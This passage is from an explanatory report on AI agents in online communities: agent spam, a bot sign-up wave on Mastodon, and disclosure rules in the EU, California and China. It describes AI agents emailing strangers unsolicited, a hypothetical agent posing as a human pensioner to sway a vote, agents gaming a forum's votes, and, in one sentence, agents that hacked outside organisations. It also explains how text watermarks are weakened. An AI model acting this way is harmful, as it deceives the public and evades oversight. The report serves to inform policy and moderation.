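Even clear disclosure sometimes went unnoticed. When an agent called Valdris pitched a Dungeons & Dragons adventure to the games site Rascal, it said that it was an AI. Five days later, a member of Rascal's team wrote back to explain the site's policy against AI work, without realising that the recipient was an agent.

### Who could stop them?

Christopher's email left Kgomo unsure whether a person had used software to contact her or the software had decided to do so itself, and unsure who would take responsibility for the exchange. There were people behind the agents. Codega identifies Valdris's user as "Maltrix", who had probably told the agent to make and sell something. Maltrix could presumably have stopped Valdris, but only the company could have stopped all the agents that were writing to Sebo.

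Tang apologised to Sebo and said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. Even if that is true, the company designed a system in which agents need income. In October its home page still featured an agent that had won a paid commission by writing to the philosopher Henry Shevlin.

By 15 September, iLands had added an unsubscribe link, and Koebler confirmed that people could use it to unsubscribe from all the network's emails. Tang said the company was still reviewing rate limits, controls to stop contact, and ways to keep several agents from approaching the same person.

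The last of these matters most. If 5,000 agents each email a well-known journalist once a year, the journalist gets about 14 emails a day. A limit on how many iLands emails one address can receive would help, but a limit on how many each agent can send would not. The company is well placed to enforce a limit per recipient, because all the emails that Tedium describes came from a domain bearing its name.

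### An honest label on unwanted mail

Most of these emails disclosed who was writing and usually why, so they were not manipulation in the sense used here. They may still have been spam. Kgomo cites the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus, which defines spam as unsolicited bulk email, so even an honest and useful message can qualify.

Kgomo argues that a message can be relevant and still uninvited, and that better messages could make the problem worse. Dismissing a generic pitch might take two seconds, while considering a plausible criticism of one's own work might take a minute. At that rate, forty generic pitches would take 80 seconds and forty tailored ones would take 40 minutes.

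Disclosure makes it easier to refuse contact from agents. Because iLands emails share a standard footer and a single sending domain, a recipient can block them all with one filter. But being easy to block gives operators a reason to hide what their agents are, as blocks on Wikipedia do.

Kgomo would require an agent that makes first contact to carry a verifiable record of whose authority it is acting under, what that authority permits, and how to reach someone who can stop it. This is closer to Wikipedia's requirement of a named operator than to a label saying that an AI wrote the message.

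### The sign-up wave

Each Mastodon server has its own administrator, rules and sign-up page, but its members can follow and reply to people on other servers in a wider network called the fediverse. A spammer who gets into one poorly guarded server can therefore reach people on many others.

On 30 August, Szell (2026) reported that attempted sign-ups on the server datasci.social had risen by more than 1,000% in recent weeks, and blamed "AI bots". Szell did not give the starting figure, and not every attempt necessarily produces an account. The server added a rule allowing only human users, which Szell said the bots "won't care" about, "but it's now explicit".

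More reports followed in September. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, collected them in *“Boom Protocol” Spam* (2026), named after a phrase connected with the accounts. One administrator rejected dozens of sign-ups by hand, then set up an automatic block that stopped 59 attempts in about eight hours. Over several days the method of attack changed repeatedly and got around each new defence.

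IFTAS asked administrators to share details privately, because whoever was responsible might be reading their public posts. This made it harder for volunteers to help one another, since an administrator outside those private groups might not hear about a defence that worked.

On 21 September the administrator of the Italian server mastodon.uno, posting as amministratore (2026), wrote that better-equipped servers had withstood an attack by AI bots but that another server, poliverso.org, had gone offline several times. It is unclear whether this attack was part of the same wave.

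### What is known about who did it

No one has publicly identified the operator. The IFTAS notice refers to "the actor in question", which suggests a single operator. On its home page, IFTAS calls the problem "GenAI Agentic bulk account creation". The operator could plausibly have used AI agents, but a simple script can also fill in sign-up forms, and a person could have rewritten it whenever volunteers found a way to block it.

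iLands came up because of a post by proprietor (2026), who runs the server wandering.shop. Someone had pointed this administrator to the sign-up spam on other servers, and the trail led to Tedium's article about iLands. That shows an association in people's minds, not a cause. X is also the only outside social network listed in the company's October count of agent activity. This is weak evidence against a link, since the count leaves out failed attempts.

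### What a small server can do

A Mastodon administrator has a few basic tools:

| Tool | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of sign-ups | A moderator accepts or rejects each applicant | Bots can fill the queue |
| Invitations only | New members need an invitation | Strangers can't apply |
| Bot flag | The account's owner turns on a setting, and the profile shows that the account is automated | It depends on the owner's honesty |
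| Blocking another server | The administrator hides or cuts off every account there | Innocent members lose contact too |

Requiring approval worked for wandering.shop, whose administrator said it had escaped the sign-up spam by making new members "knock first". But approval can overwhelm a server's moderators. Spiegel (2026), in *購読スパムとかフォローだけスパムとか*, a Japanese blog post on the wave, explains that spam applications pile up and bury the genuine ones. If a server's applications rose elevenfold, from five a week to 55, reviewing them at two minutes each would take 110 minutes instead of 10, and 50 of the applicants would be bots. Spiegel avoids the problem by keeping a personal server closed to new members.

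A bot flag helps readers recognise a weather bot or an honest agent. Blocking a server is much more forceful. If 40 bots get into a server with 300 human members, administrators of other servers can block it to stop all 40 at once, but this also cuts off the 300 people. IFTAS offers shared server blocklists that save administrators time, but a mistake on a list can spread to every server that uses it.

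These tools don't help much when spammers take over existing accounts. Hof (2026), in *Fediverse Report*, describes spam in October from compromised accounts on the server TechHub. Its administrators couldn't simply ban all the compromised accounts, because they belonged to legitimate users.

Some fixes have to come from Mastodon's developers. Attackers had recently abused a method that apps use to create accounts, and version 5.0, released on 2 December, marks that method as obsolete (Mastodon, 2026). According to Mastodon's notes for developers, apps can instead send new users through the authorisation process that most apps already use for logging in. Attackers will lose the old method once servers stop accepting it, but moderators will still have to work out which applicants are people.

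### Why the work falls on volunteers

Mastodon has no central moderation team to approve members for every server. An IFTAS survey of more than 400 servers, published in October and summarised by Hof, found that automated spam and AI agents were moderators' main challenges. Of the servers with more than ten accounts, 58% had all-volunteer moderation teams.

Many servers also lose money. Among those that reported their finances, 65% ran a deficit each month, and together they had about €85,000 in monthly costs and €37,000 in income. Few could afford to hire a moderator for a bad week. IFTAS's *The 2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Report Is Here* (2026) had already reported an average of one moderator for every 3,500 users.

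In the October survey, 27% of respondents had felt close to burnout in the past year, and another 14% had burned out. The question covered all their community duties, so AI agents explain only part of it. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, describes the same pressure on Reddit, where she moderates the history forum AskHistorians. She calls the new task of keeping communities human "as grueling as it is fraught".

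The division into small servers also makes it harder to spot one operator running many accounts. If an operator opens one account on each of 500 servers, each administrator sees only a single odd newcomer. A shared service could reveal the other 499, and 60% of respondents wanted to hand bot and spam defence to one. The service would need sign-up data from many servers, so administrators would have to trust it with information about their members.

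### The case for letting some agents in

Some agents do read the rules and follow them. The policy of the server toot.wales stated that AI agents must pay a $100 account fee and $10 per email, and must have a named human owner. On 16 September, jaz (2026), who helps run the server, posted an email from an agent called Arkady, which had signed up before reading the policy and had not posted anything. Arkady disclosed that it was an AI, apologised, said it could not meet the terms and asked for its account to be deleted.

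Valdris, the agent that wrote to Rascal, behaved similarly the next day. It checked the guidelines of another games site, EN World, found that the site did not accept AI-generated work, and did not write to it. So Szell's remark that bots won't care about a humans-only rule may be right about bulk sign-ups, but it doesn't hold for every agent. The rule also takes almost no effort to write.

Arkady still created work because it read the policy too late, and someone had to handle its email and account. Showing the policy before the sign-up form might have avoided that. The fee is less targeted. The $110 that jaz said Arkady owed would cover about 16 months of running an average iLands agent, so few honest agents could pay it, and a dishonest operator would ignore it.

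A ban on all agents also excludes useful ones. On a server for an island community, an account marked as automated that posts ferry cancellations could help many people and create almost no work for moderators. iLands lists agents that found paying customers, including one that earned $25 for a history of the Hoosac Tunnel. The company chose these examples to promote itself, but they suggest that some people want what agents offer.

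Another agent on its list, a songwriter called Rob, waits for customers at a public storefront instead of emailing them. A server could similarly require an agent to post from a flagged account that people choose to follow, name an owner, and reply only to those who have shown they want contact, as X already requires. Members who aren't interested would never have to deal with the agent. Moderators would still have to decide which agents to admit and check that they kept to the terms, so a server with one tired volunteer could reasonably refuse them all.

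## The EU AI Act: the duty to say that something is an AI

The European Union can regulate the companies that build AI agents, whereas a volunteer who runs a Mastodon server can only ban the agents. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has been phased in since August 2024, requires those companies to design their systems so that people know when they are dealing with an AI. It also requires marks or labels on much of what AI produces. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. They depend on the AI system rather than the website, so they cover an agent on a small gardening forum as well as one on Facebook.

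The article is short, and most of the detail comes from the *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published on 20 July. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*.

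### Providers and deployers

A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. If a shop buys a chatbot from a software company, the software company is the provider and the shop is the deployer. A shop that builds its own chatbot is both. The operator of an agent is usually its deployer and, if they built it, often its provider too.

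| Paragraph | Who bears the duty | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Design the system so that people know they are interacting with an AI | The AI is obvious |
| 50(2) | Provider | Mark AI-made text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it | Standard editing and other minor changes |
| 50(3) | Deployer | Tell people when a system infers their emotions, or sorts them into categories, from biometric data | – |
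| 50(4) | Deployer | Label deepfakes, and AI-made text that informs the public on matters of public interest | For text, human review plus editorial responsibility; for art and satire, a lighter form of label |
| 50(5) | Whoever owes the information | Give it clearly, at the latest on first contact | – |

The first four paragraphs also have exceptions for criminal investigations. Paragraph 3 has little bearing on communities whose members mainly write to one another.

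Companies outside the EU have the same duties if people in the EU use what their systems produce. The Commission makes an exception for uses that a company could not foresee, but a deployer that posts a deepfake on a website open to users worldwide can hardly claim that it could not foresee use in the EU.

### When an AI has to identify itself

Under Article 50(1), as the European Commission interprets it, a system has to pass four tests before the duty applies:

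- It is an AI system. An automatic out-of-office reply is not.
- Its provider intends it to interact with people, so that information or actions can pass in both directions. The AI may be the one that starts the exchange.
- The interaction is direct, meaning that the AI itself communicates with the person.
- There are people at the other end, and not only other programs.

The Commission's examples of systems that meet the directness test include AI bots on social networks. The test excludes a member who asks a chatbot for an answer, checks it and posts it. For a company to avoid the duty, an employee must properly review the replies and send them, and having the power to step in is not enough.

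Much of Moltbook probably falls outside the duty because people can read what the agents there write to one another but cannot reply. The duty would apply as soon as one of those agents emailed a stranger.

A provider can leave out the notice if it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission takes this standard from EU consumer law and limits the exception to cases where almost no doubt is left. A coding tool that only professional developers can use may qualify. A system open to the general public does not, because the public includes children and people who know little about AI. The exception therefore excludes nearly every agent on an open forum. Experienced Wikipedia editors recognised TomWikiAssist by its style, but a newcomer who met it on a talk page might not have.

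A single prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The Commission rejects several weaker forms:

- a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions
- a mark that only software can read
- a vague word such as "assistant"
- a general statement that a website uses AI

The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks. Riskier uses, such as financial advice and AI companions, are likely to need reminders.

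The timing rule in Article 50(5) is hard to apply on forums because each person must be told that an agent is an AI by their own first contact with it, and people join threads halfway through. A notice in an agent's first comment doesn't help someone who sees only its tenth. A provider that relied only on Reddit's label, which appears on the profile, could also fall short, and would do better to include a short notice in every comment.

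The Act also excludes AI systems that researchers develop and use solely for science. For example, the Commission says that a study testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation would not need a notice. A team that repeated the Zurich Reddit experiment inside the EU might claim the same exclusion, but it would still have to satisfy research ethics and data protection law.

### Agents and the strangers they meet

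Unlike a chatbot, which people normally choose to open, an agent may approach people who have never heard of it, as the iLands agents did by email. The European Commission says the duty is owed to these people as well as to the person who instructs the agent. If a provider cannot tell in advance whether an agent will interact with people, it must design the agent to say it is an AI wherever such interaction is reasonably likely. One of the Commission's examples is an AI label at the top of an agent's email.

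Under the guidelines, an agent must also disclose the person it is acting for. This goes further than Article 50(1), which mentions only disclosing that the system is an AI. The Commission argues that people need to know who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for what it does. A court could decide that the article does not support the extra requirement.

That would be a real loss, because naming the person or company behind an agent does more against manipulation than the word "AI". Suppose the battery company's 30 agents on the cycling forum all disclosed that they were AIs. Readers could still take them for the agents of 30 satisfied customers. If each one also disclosed that it was working for the battery company, the trick would fail. (EU consumer law already forbids a trader to pose as a consumer, with or without AI.)

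The same disclosure would have told Kgomo who was behind the email from Christopher, but not how to reach that person or stop the agent. She would also have had to trust that the disclosure was true. The Commission suggests that agents could carry verifiable credentials where feasible, for instance in the EU's digital identity wallets.

None of this is intent disclosure. An agent could truthfully name the political party it works for without revealing that its task is to change the reader's vote.

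### Marks for software to find

Article 50(2) requires marking AI-made content so that software can recognise it, and making a means of detection available. Summarising or substantially rewriting a text triggers this duty, but correcting its spelling or translating it does not. An agent's post therefore needs a mark, but its browser actions, such as upvotes, do not.

Independent experts wrote a voluntary code to help companies comply, which the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page dates to 10 June 2026. Its two sections cover marking by providers and labelling by deployers. The code does not cover the duty in Article 50(1) to tell people they are interacting with an AI, so a company that makes forum agents can follow the code in full and still break that article.

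According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), providers that sign must generally combine digitally signed metadata (information attached to a file) with a watermark that people cannot perceive. They must also offer detection tools, generally free of charge, and make watermark detection work across companies by 2 February 2027. The requirements are simpler for plain text, which cannot carry metadata. A paragraph copied from a file into a comment box loses the file's metadata.

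The remaining option is to watermark the words themselves. One common method splits the vocabulary into two halves and nudges the model toward one of them. The split looks random to readers, but the provider can reproduce it. Suppose people take 50% of their words from the favoured half and the watermarked model takes 70%. In a 200-word post, a person would use about 100 favoured words and the model about 140. The standard deviation for human posts is about 7 words, so fewer than one in ten million would reach 140 by chance.

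Short comments are much harder to identify. In 20 words, the model would use about 14 favoured words and a person about 10, but about 6% of human comments would reach 14 by chance, and a forum that flagged every comment with at least 14 would wrongly flag them. The forum could get a firmer answer by pooling many comments from one account, though an operator could make that harder by spreading comments over many accounts. Rewording the text with another program also weakens the mark.

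According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed the code by 18 November 2026, with 103 signing the provider section and 219 the deployer section. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed as providers. X is not on the list. Signing is voluntary and does not prove that a company complies, but authorities may ask companies that have not signed for more evidence.

When the rules began, companies were at different stages in marking AI-generated text. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark Claude's writing. OpenAI used signed metadata and watermarks for other media and planned to extend them to text as standards matured, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

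Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking AI-generated content. Jarovsky (2026) noted the end of this grace period in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. It applied only to marking, so existing chatbots and agents still had to disclose that they were AI. If providers comply, the marks should also help platforms such as Instagram find unlabelled AI images.

### Deepfakes and text on public affairs

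Deployers, under Article 50(4), owe people labels that they can see or hear without any special tool. A mark for software is not enough.

A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or recording that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission reads "existing" to include anyone who could plausibly exist. An AI-made portrait of an imaginary pensioner can therefore be a deepfake, while a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical still need a disclosure, but it can take a form that does not spoil them.

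AI-made text needs a label if the deployer publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The Commission applies this to opinions as well as facts, and to subjects including politics, public health, consumer safety and the environment. A post about local elections on an open forum probably needs a label, but a fantasy novel or a message in a small private chat group does not.

The deployer can omit the label on text under two conditions. First, someone with relevant knowledge must have reviewed the substance, including the facts, or an editor must have exercised real control over it. Second, a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility, and its identity and contact details must be easy to find. A quick grammar check does not count as review. If an AI makes a substantive change after the editor has approved the text, the exception no longer applies.

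This exception suits newspapers better than agents. If an agent posts 500 comments a day, someone would need to check every one. At three minutes each, that is 25 hours of work a day, so the agent's operator would have to hire several reviewers, slow the agent down or add the label.

### Three posts in one thread

Suppose a public forum for a European city has a thread about whether to ban gas boilers. A heat-pump company's support agent answers a question about noise. A hobbyist's agent, built with open-source software, posts a summary of the council's plan. A campaign group uses an AI agent to run the account of "Marta", supposedly a local pensioner. The agent writes as Marta that the ban will leave old people freezing, and argues with anyone who disagrees.

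| | Support agent | Hobbyist's agent | "Marta" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the AI interact directly? | Yes | Yes, if it answers replies | Yes, if it posts its own replies |
| Is it obviously an AI? | No | No | No |
| Does the exemption for personal use help? | No | Yes, but only with a deployer's duties | No |
| Must readers learn that it is an AI? | Yes | Yes, though it may be unclear who must ensure it | Yes |
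| Must the deployer label the text? | Not for a plain product answer | No | Yes, unless the group reviews it and takes public responsibility |

The support agent is the easiest case. It has to disclose that it is an AI and that it acts for the company. Calling it "Heat Pump Assistant" would not be enough, and since anyone can read the forum, its provider cannot argue that everyone would know it is an AI. Its answer about noise is ordinary product information, but if it claimed that heat pumps would cut the city's emissions, the company might also need to label the text, because the Commission does not treat sustainability claims as product description.

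The exemption for personal, non-professional activity frees the hobbyist from the duty to label the summary. The exemption does not cover providers, and the Act does not excuse open-source systems from Article 50. If the hobbyist downloaded a complete agent, the people who released it under their own name are its provider and should have built in the notice. People who publish only components, such as a model or a software library, do not have this duty. A hobbyist who assembled the agent from such parts may be its provider and have the same duty of disclosure as a company. But the guidelines do not discuss this case, and a user who posts under a nickname for fun may not be putting a system into service "under their own name".

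A user can also lose the exemption by regularly earning money from an activity, because that makes the activity professional. A user whose iLands agent regularly sold research could therefore have to add the labels required of deployers.

Marta's operator has the most duties and the strongest reason to ignore them. The agent argues with people directly, so it should disclose that it is an AI and whom it serves. The campaign group should label its comments about the ban, and also Marta's portrait if it is a realistic AI image. Claiming editorial responsibility would not help a covert account, because the group would then have to publish its name and contact details.

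Small changes to the facts would change which disclosure duties apply, even though readers would see identical comments. If an employee of the group checked each reply and sent it personally, readers would no longer be interacting directly with the AI, and only the duty to label public-interest text would remain. If a private citizen did the same as a hobby, Article 50 would require no visible disclosure.

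Article 50(1) also leaves a gap when a deployer switches off a notice that the provider built in, because the duty applies only to providers. A company that modifies a system and puts it into service under its own name becomes a provider itself, and the Commission gives retraining on new data as an example of such a modification. Deleting one line from an agent's instructions is a much smaller change, so it is less clear whether that would make the deployer a provider.

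### No limit on agents or posts

Article 50 does not limit the number of agents or how much they post. The law firm Paul Weiss points out that it requires transparency about AI but does not restrict AI itself. An operator could fill the boiler thread with 1,000 agents, each posting every minute, and still comply if every agent disclosed that it was an AI and every post carried the required marks and labels.

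Agents that only vote may not need to disclose anything. A vote is hardly a two-way exchange, and the Commission does not count a browser action as AI-made content. The 40 agents that controlled the gardening forum's front page with their votes could probably have done so without breaching Article 50. The article also does not cover cascades, which can happen without concealment.

Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, argues that the new rules can strengthen transparency and accountability but cannot by themselves deal with the wider threats to European democracies. The rules also do not limit the scale of AI activity in online communities.

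### What falls on the platform

A forum that only carries other people's AI content is not a deployer of it. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but the AI Act does not make them liable for a member's undeclared AI agent. A platform that offers its own chatbot, however, can be the provider of that system.

The duty to deal with bots as a group comes from another law, the Digital Services Act. Its strictest rules cover very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and include Facebook, Instagram and X. Under Articles 34 and 35, the companies that run them must assess systemic risks, such as harm to elections and public debate, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. They must also consider how fake accounts and automated use contribute to those risks.

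If the boiler thread were on such a platform, the company would have to consider whether hundreds of accounts like Marta's could distort a local election, as well as whether Marta carried a label. The law leaves much of the response to the platform, which might choose better detection, rate limits or demotion. That flexibility is sensible, but it also means that the statute sets no maximum number of bots.

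The law lists prominent marking of deceptive images, audio and video as one measure. According to the European Commission, this measure applies whether or not AI made them, so it is broader than the AI Act's rule on deepfakes. It does not mention text, so comments like Marta's fall under the general duty to reduce risk.

Neither a city forum with 20,000 members nor an ordinary Mastodon server has systemic-risk duties. This spares volunteers a lot of paperwork, but it also means that EU law doesn't require anyone to assess the community-wide effects of agents in the places where they could most easily outnumber people.

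### Fines and early enforcement

A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A group with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. Many companies that release agents are young, so the €15 million figure is misleading for them.

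Besides imposing fines, authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). For an agent platform with little revenue, losing access to the EU could matter far more than a fine.

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office oversees only systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and AI that is part of a very large platform or search engine. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain.

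Member states were supposed to have their national authorities in place by August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of a single contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

The most prominent actions since August have concerned other parts of the law. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 1 September the Commission sent more than 30 AI companies information requests about safety, security and copyright. The Commission is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes this as the first test of enforcement and raises the question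 of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. These actions do not show how authorities will treat an agent that fails to disclose on a forum that it is an AI.

A complaint about Marta would probably go to a national authority, because the campaign group is a deployer and did not make the model. The authority would have to identify who runs the account before it could fine anyone. The forum's operators may have only an email address and an IP address, and the group is unlikely to have registered under its own name because it was posing as a pensioner.

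## California and China: two other designs for disclosure law

California and China had disclosure rules in force before the EU's duty on AI providers applied, and they put the burden on different people. Since July 2019, California's SB 1001 has forbidden people to use an undeclared bot for certain kinds of deception. China's labelling measures, which took effect in September 2025, require labels on AI-made content whether or not anyone means to deceive, and they make platforms check for unlabelled content.

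### What California forbids

SB 1001 defines a bot as an automated online account on which all, or "substantially all", of the actions or posts do not come from a person. The text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1001* (2018), does not mention AI, so a simple script counts as much as an AI agent. It applies on any public website or app, however small. A person or company that uses a bot breaks the law only if all of the following are true:

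- The bot communicates or interacts online with someone in California.
- The user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
- The user does so in order to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
- The aim is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

A bot that poses as a human may therefore be legal if what it tells people is true. If such a bot posts the correct price and capacity of a kettle, it is hard to argue that it deceives anyone about the content. If it also claimed to have owned the kettle for years, the content would be false.

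AI agents make intent harder to prove. If an operator gave an agent instructions as loose as TomWikiAssist's and it began recommending kettles under a human name, the operator might not have intended to mislead anyone. This definition of a bot also probably excludes an account with 100 posts if a person wrote 40 of them and an agent wrote the other 60.

People who use bots are not liable under SB 1001 if they disclose that the account is a bot. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with, but it does not have to name the operator or reveal the bot's purpose. The battery company could satisfy the law by labeling its 30 agents as bots, without revealing that it runs them all. Other laws, such as California's rules on false advertising, would still apply.

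### Who looks for the bots?

SB 1001 states that it imposes no duty on the service providers of online platforms, but the bill originally did. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018) describes a version that would have required platforms to let users report suspected bots, to respond quickly to those reports and to send regular reports to the state's attorney general. A later draft counted a response within 72 hours as quick enough and would have required the platform to decide whether to disclose that the account was a bot or remove it. Legislators dropped all these duties before passing the bill.

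That decision protected some people as well as companies. If a mayor's supporters reported an anonymous critic as a bot 50 times, a platform with three days to decide might demand identification or remove the account to be safe. The final law doesn't require the platform to do either, though it also doesn't require it to look for real bots.

The law firm Perkins Coie notes that SB 1001 gives individuals no right to sue. The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation under a separate unfair competition law. The firm adds that companies may not know whether they are dealing with a Californian, because it is often difficult or impossible to tell where someone online is located.

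Reported enforcement cases are hard to find more than seven years after the law took effect. That does not show that operators have complied, because to win a case the attorney general would have to find the bot, identify its operator and prove what the operator intended.

### The attempt to cover every bot that seems human

AB 410, a 2025 California bill, would have removed the need to prove intent. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025), anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it said in its first message that it was a bot, answered truthfully when asked, and did not otherwise mislead people about its identity. The bill covered AI-run accounts that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, whatever the topic. Local prosecutors as well as the attorney general could have sought $1,000 per violation.

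AB 410 would also have repealed the exemption for platforms. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) explains that platforms would have had to disclose their own bots, but the bill did not require them to look for other people's bots.

The Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to 2. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations then warned in *AB 410* (2025) of potentially significant costs to the courts. The bill stalled in committee on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), and never became law. The record does not show that cost was the reason.

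### Is a compulsory bot label compelled speech?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to AB 410. According to the Assembly committee, the EFF argued that a disclosure rule for all chatbots, and not only deceptive ones, serves no significant interest and violates the First Amendment's free-speech protections. Some bots simply deliver a person's words, such as prewritten answers to common questions. The EFF added that people also code the more sophisticated bots. US courts treat forcing people to speak much like forcing them to be silent, so a compulsory label needs a justification.

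One reply is that an AI agent's words may not be anybody's speech. The committee quotes the law professor Cass Sunstein, who argues that AI has no more free-speech rights than a toaster, but that restricting AI might still violate its users' rights. It also cites Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in the 2024 Supreme Court case *Moody v. NetChoice*. Barrett suggested that technology may weaken the connection between what a system does and a person's right to free speech.

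This reply works better for some agents than for others. An operator has a weak claim to an agent's opinions after telling it to post whatever it likes, but a much stronger one after spending a week writing down political views for it to express. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh and colleagues, whom the committee also quotes, accept that an agent instructed in such detail may convey a person's ideas, and they expect courts to have trouble deciding which agents do. Barrett's opinion is also limited support, because the case was about how platforms moderate posts and no other justice's view depends on it.

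The committee also replies that a label is a mild burden. A labelled bot can still post anything, and courts routinely uphold disclosure rules because they restrict speech less than the alternatives. This is the better argument, although a label can reduce a speaker's audience, as it can on Instagram.

AB 410's author also agreed to exempt bots with some form of human oversight, which addresses much of the EFF's objection. But the exemption would have benefited the Zurich team, who reviewed their AI-written comments before posting them on Reddit. No court has ruled on these arguments as they apply to AB 410, because the bill never took effect.

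### California's newer laws

California has since moved closer to China's approach for images, video and audio. Its AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and legislators had rewritten parts of it by the end of September. Under SB 1000, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, companies that make publicly accessible generative AI must embed a mark in these media where technically feasible. The mark identifies the company, the system and the time of creation. The bill removed an earlier threshold of one million monthly users and a requirement to offer users a visible label.

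From 1 January 2027, large platforms must detect embedded data about a file's origin, show users whether it identifies the file as AI-made, and avoid knowingly removing it. These duties are in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), which adds that platforms need not keep or display personal information. The original platform rules, in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), apply to services with more than two million monthly users. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a platform that ignored one duty for 30 days could owe $150,000.

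However, agents in online communities mostly post text, and TechInformed notes that the act's duties on AI companies do not cover text. Other new laws cover particular uses. Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026) reports that businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue must tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot. Another law forbids companion chatbots used by children from claiming to be human. Neither law would require an ordinary agent on a gardening forum to disclose anything.

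### How China makes platforms check

China's measures cover AI-made text as well as images, audio, video and virtual scenes. *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025, English translation in AGORA) distinguishes explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels in a file's data. AI services must add an implicit label that includes the service's name or code and a reference number for the content. Certain kinds of service, listed in an earlier regulation, must also add explicit labels.

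People who publish AI content must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. The platform must provide that tool, remind people to use it and carry out these checks:

| What the platform finds | What its label must tell readers |
|---|---|
| An implicit label in the file's metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No implicit label, but the user declares AI content | The content may be AI-generated |
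| Neither of these, but an explicit label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |
| None of these | No label required |

When any of the first three rows applies, the platform also adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata, so a later platform can tell which others have carried the file.

For comments, which usually carry no metadata, the platform has to rely on the user's honesty or on its own detector. Suppose a detector catches 70% of undeclared AI comments and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. On a site with 100,000 comments, the results would depend heavily on how many were AI-made:

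| Undeclared AI comments | Correctly flagged | Human comments wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 1,980 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 1,800 | 20% |
| 60,000 | 42,000 | 800 | 2% |

The same detector would be reasonably reliable in an agent-majority community, but on a quiet hobby forum, most of the comments it flagged would be written by people. The word "suspected" makes the label less accusatory, and the comment stays up, but the measures do not set out a way for its author to appeal.

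Users can also ask an AI service for output without an explicit label. The service may agree if its terms make the user's labelling duties clear, and it must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. An operator could legally obtain unlabelled comments this way but would still have to declare them when posting.

The measures set no fines and leave penalties to other laws. A mandatory national standard, issued at almost the same time, covers labelling methods. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* describes such standards as having nearly the same authority as law.

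Companies must give regulators material about their labelling when they register algorithms or undergo safety assessments. Compliance is still hard to judge from outside, because the measures do not require platforms to publish how many posts they label, how many they miss or how often their labels are wrong. A large number of visible labels could therefore mean that the checks work well or that many people declare their AI content.

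### Where the two laws differ

| | California's SB 1001 | China's measures |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Using a bot to deceive someone in order to sell something or influence a vote | Generating or publishing AI-made content |
| Who must act | The person or company using the bot | The AI service, the person who publishes the content, and the platform |
| How a breach is found | The attorney general has to learn of it and investigate | Platforms check uploads, and regulators oversee them |
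| Anonymous speech | The operator can declare a bot without giving a name | The visible label need not name the author, but metadata and logs can leave a trail |

The triggers can produce opposite results. If a company pays a student to paste AI-written praise into a forum by hand, China's measures require a label, but SB 1001 does not apply because a person is running the account. If a simple script posts false slogans that a person wrote, SB 1001 can apply, but China's measures do not because the content is not AI-made.

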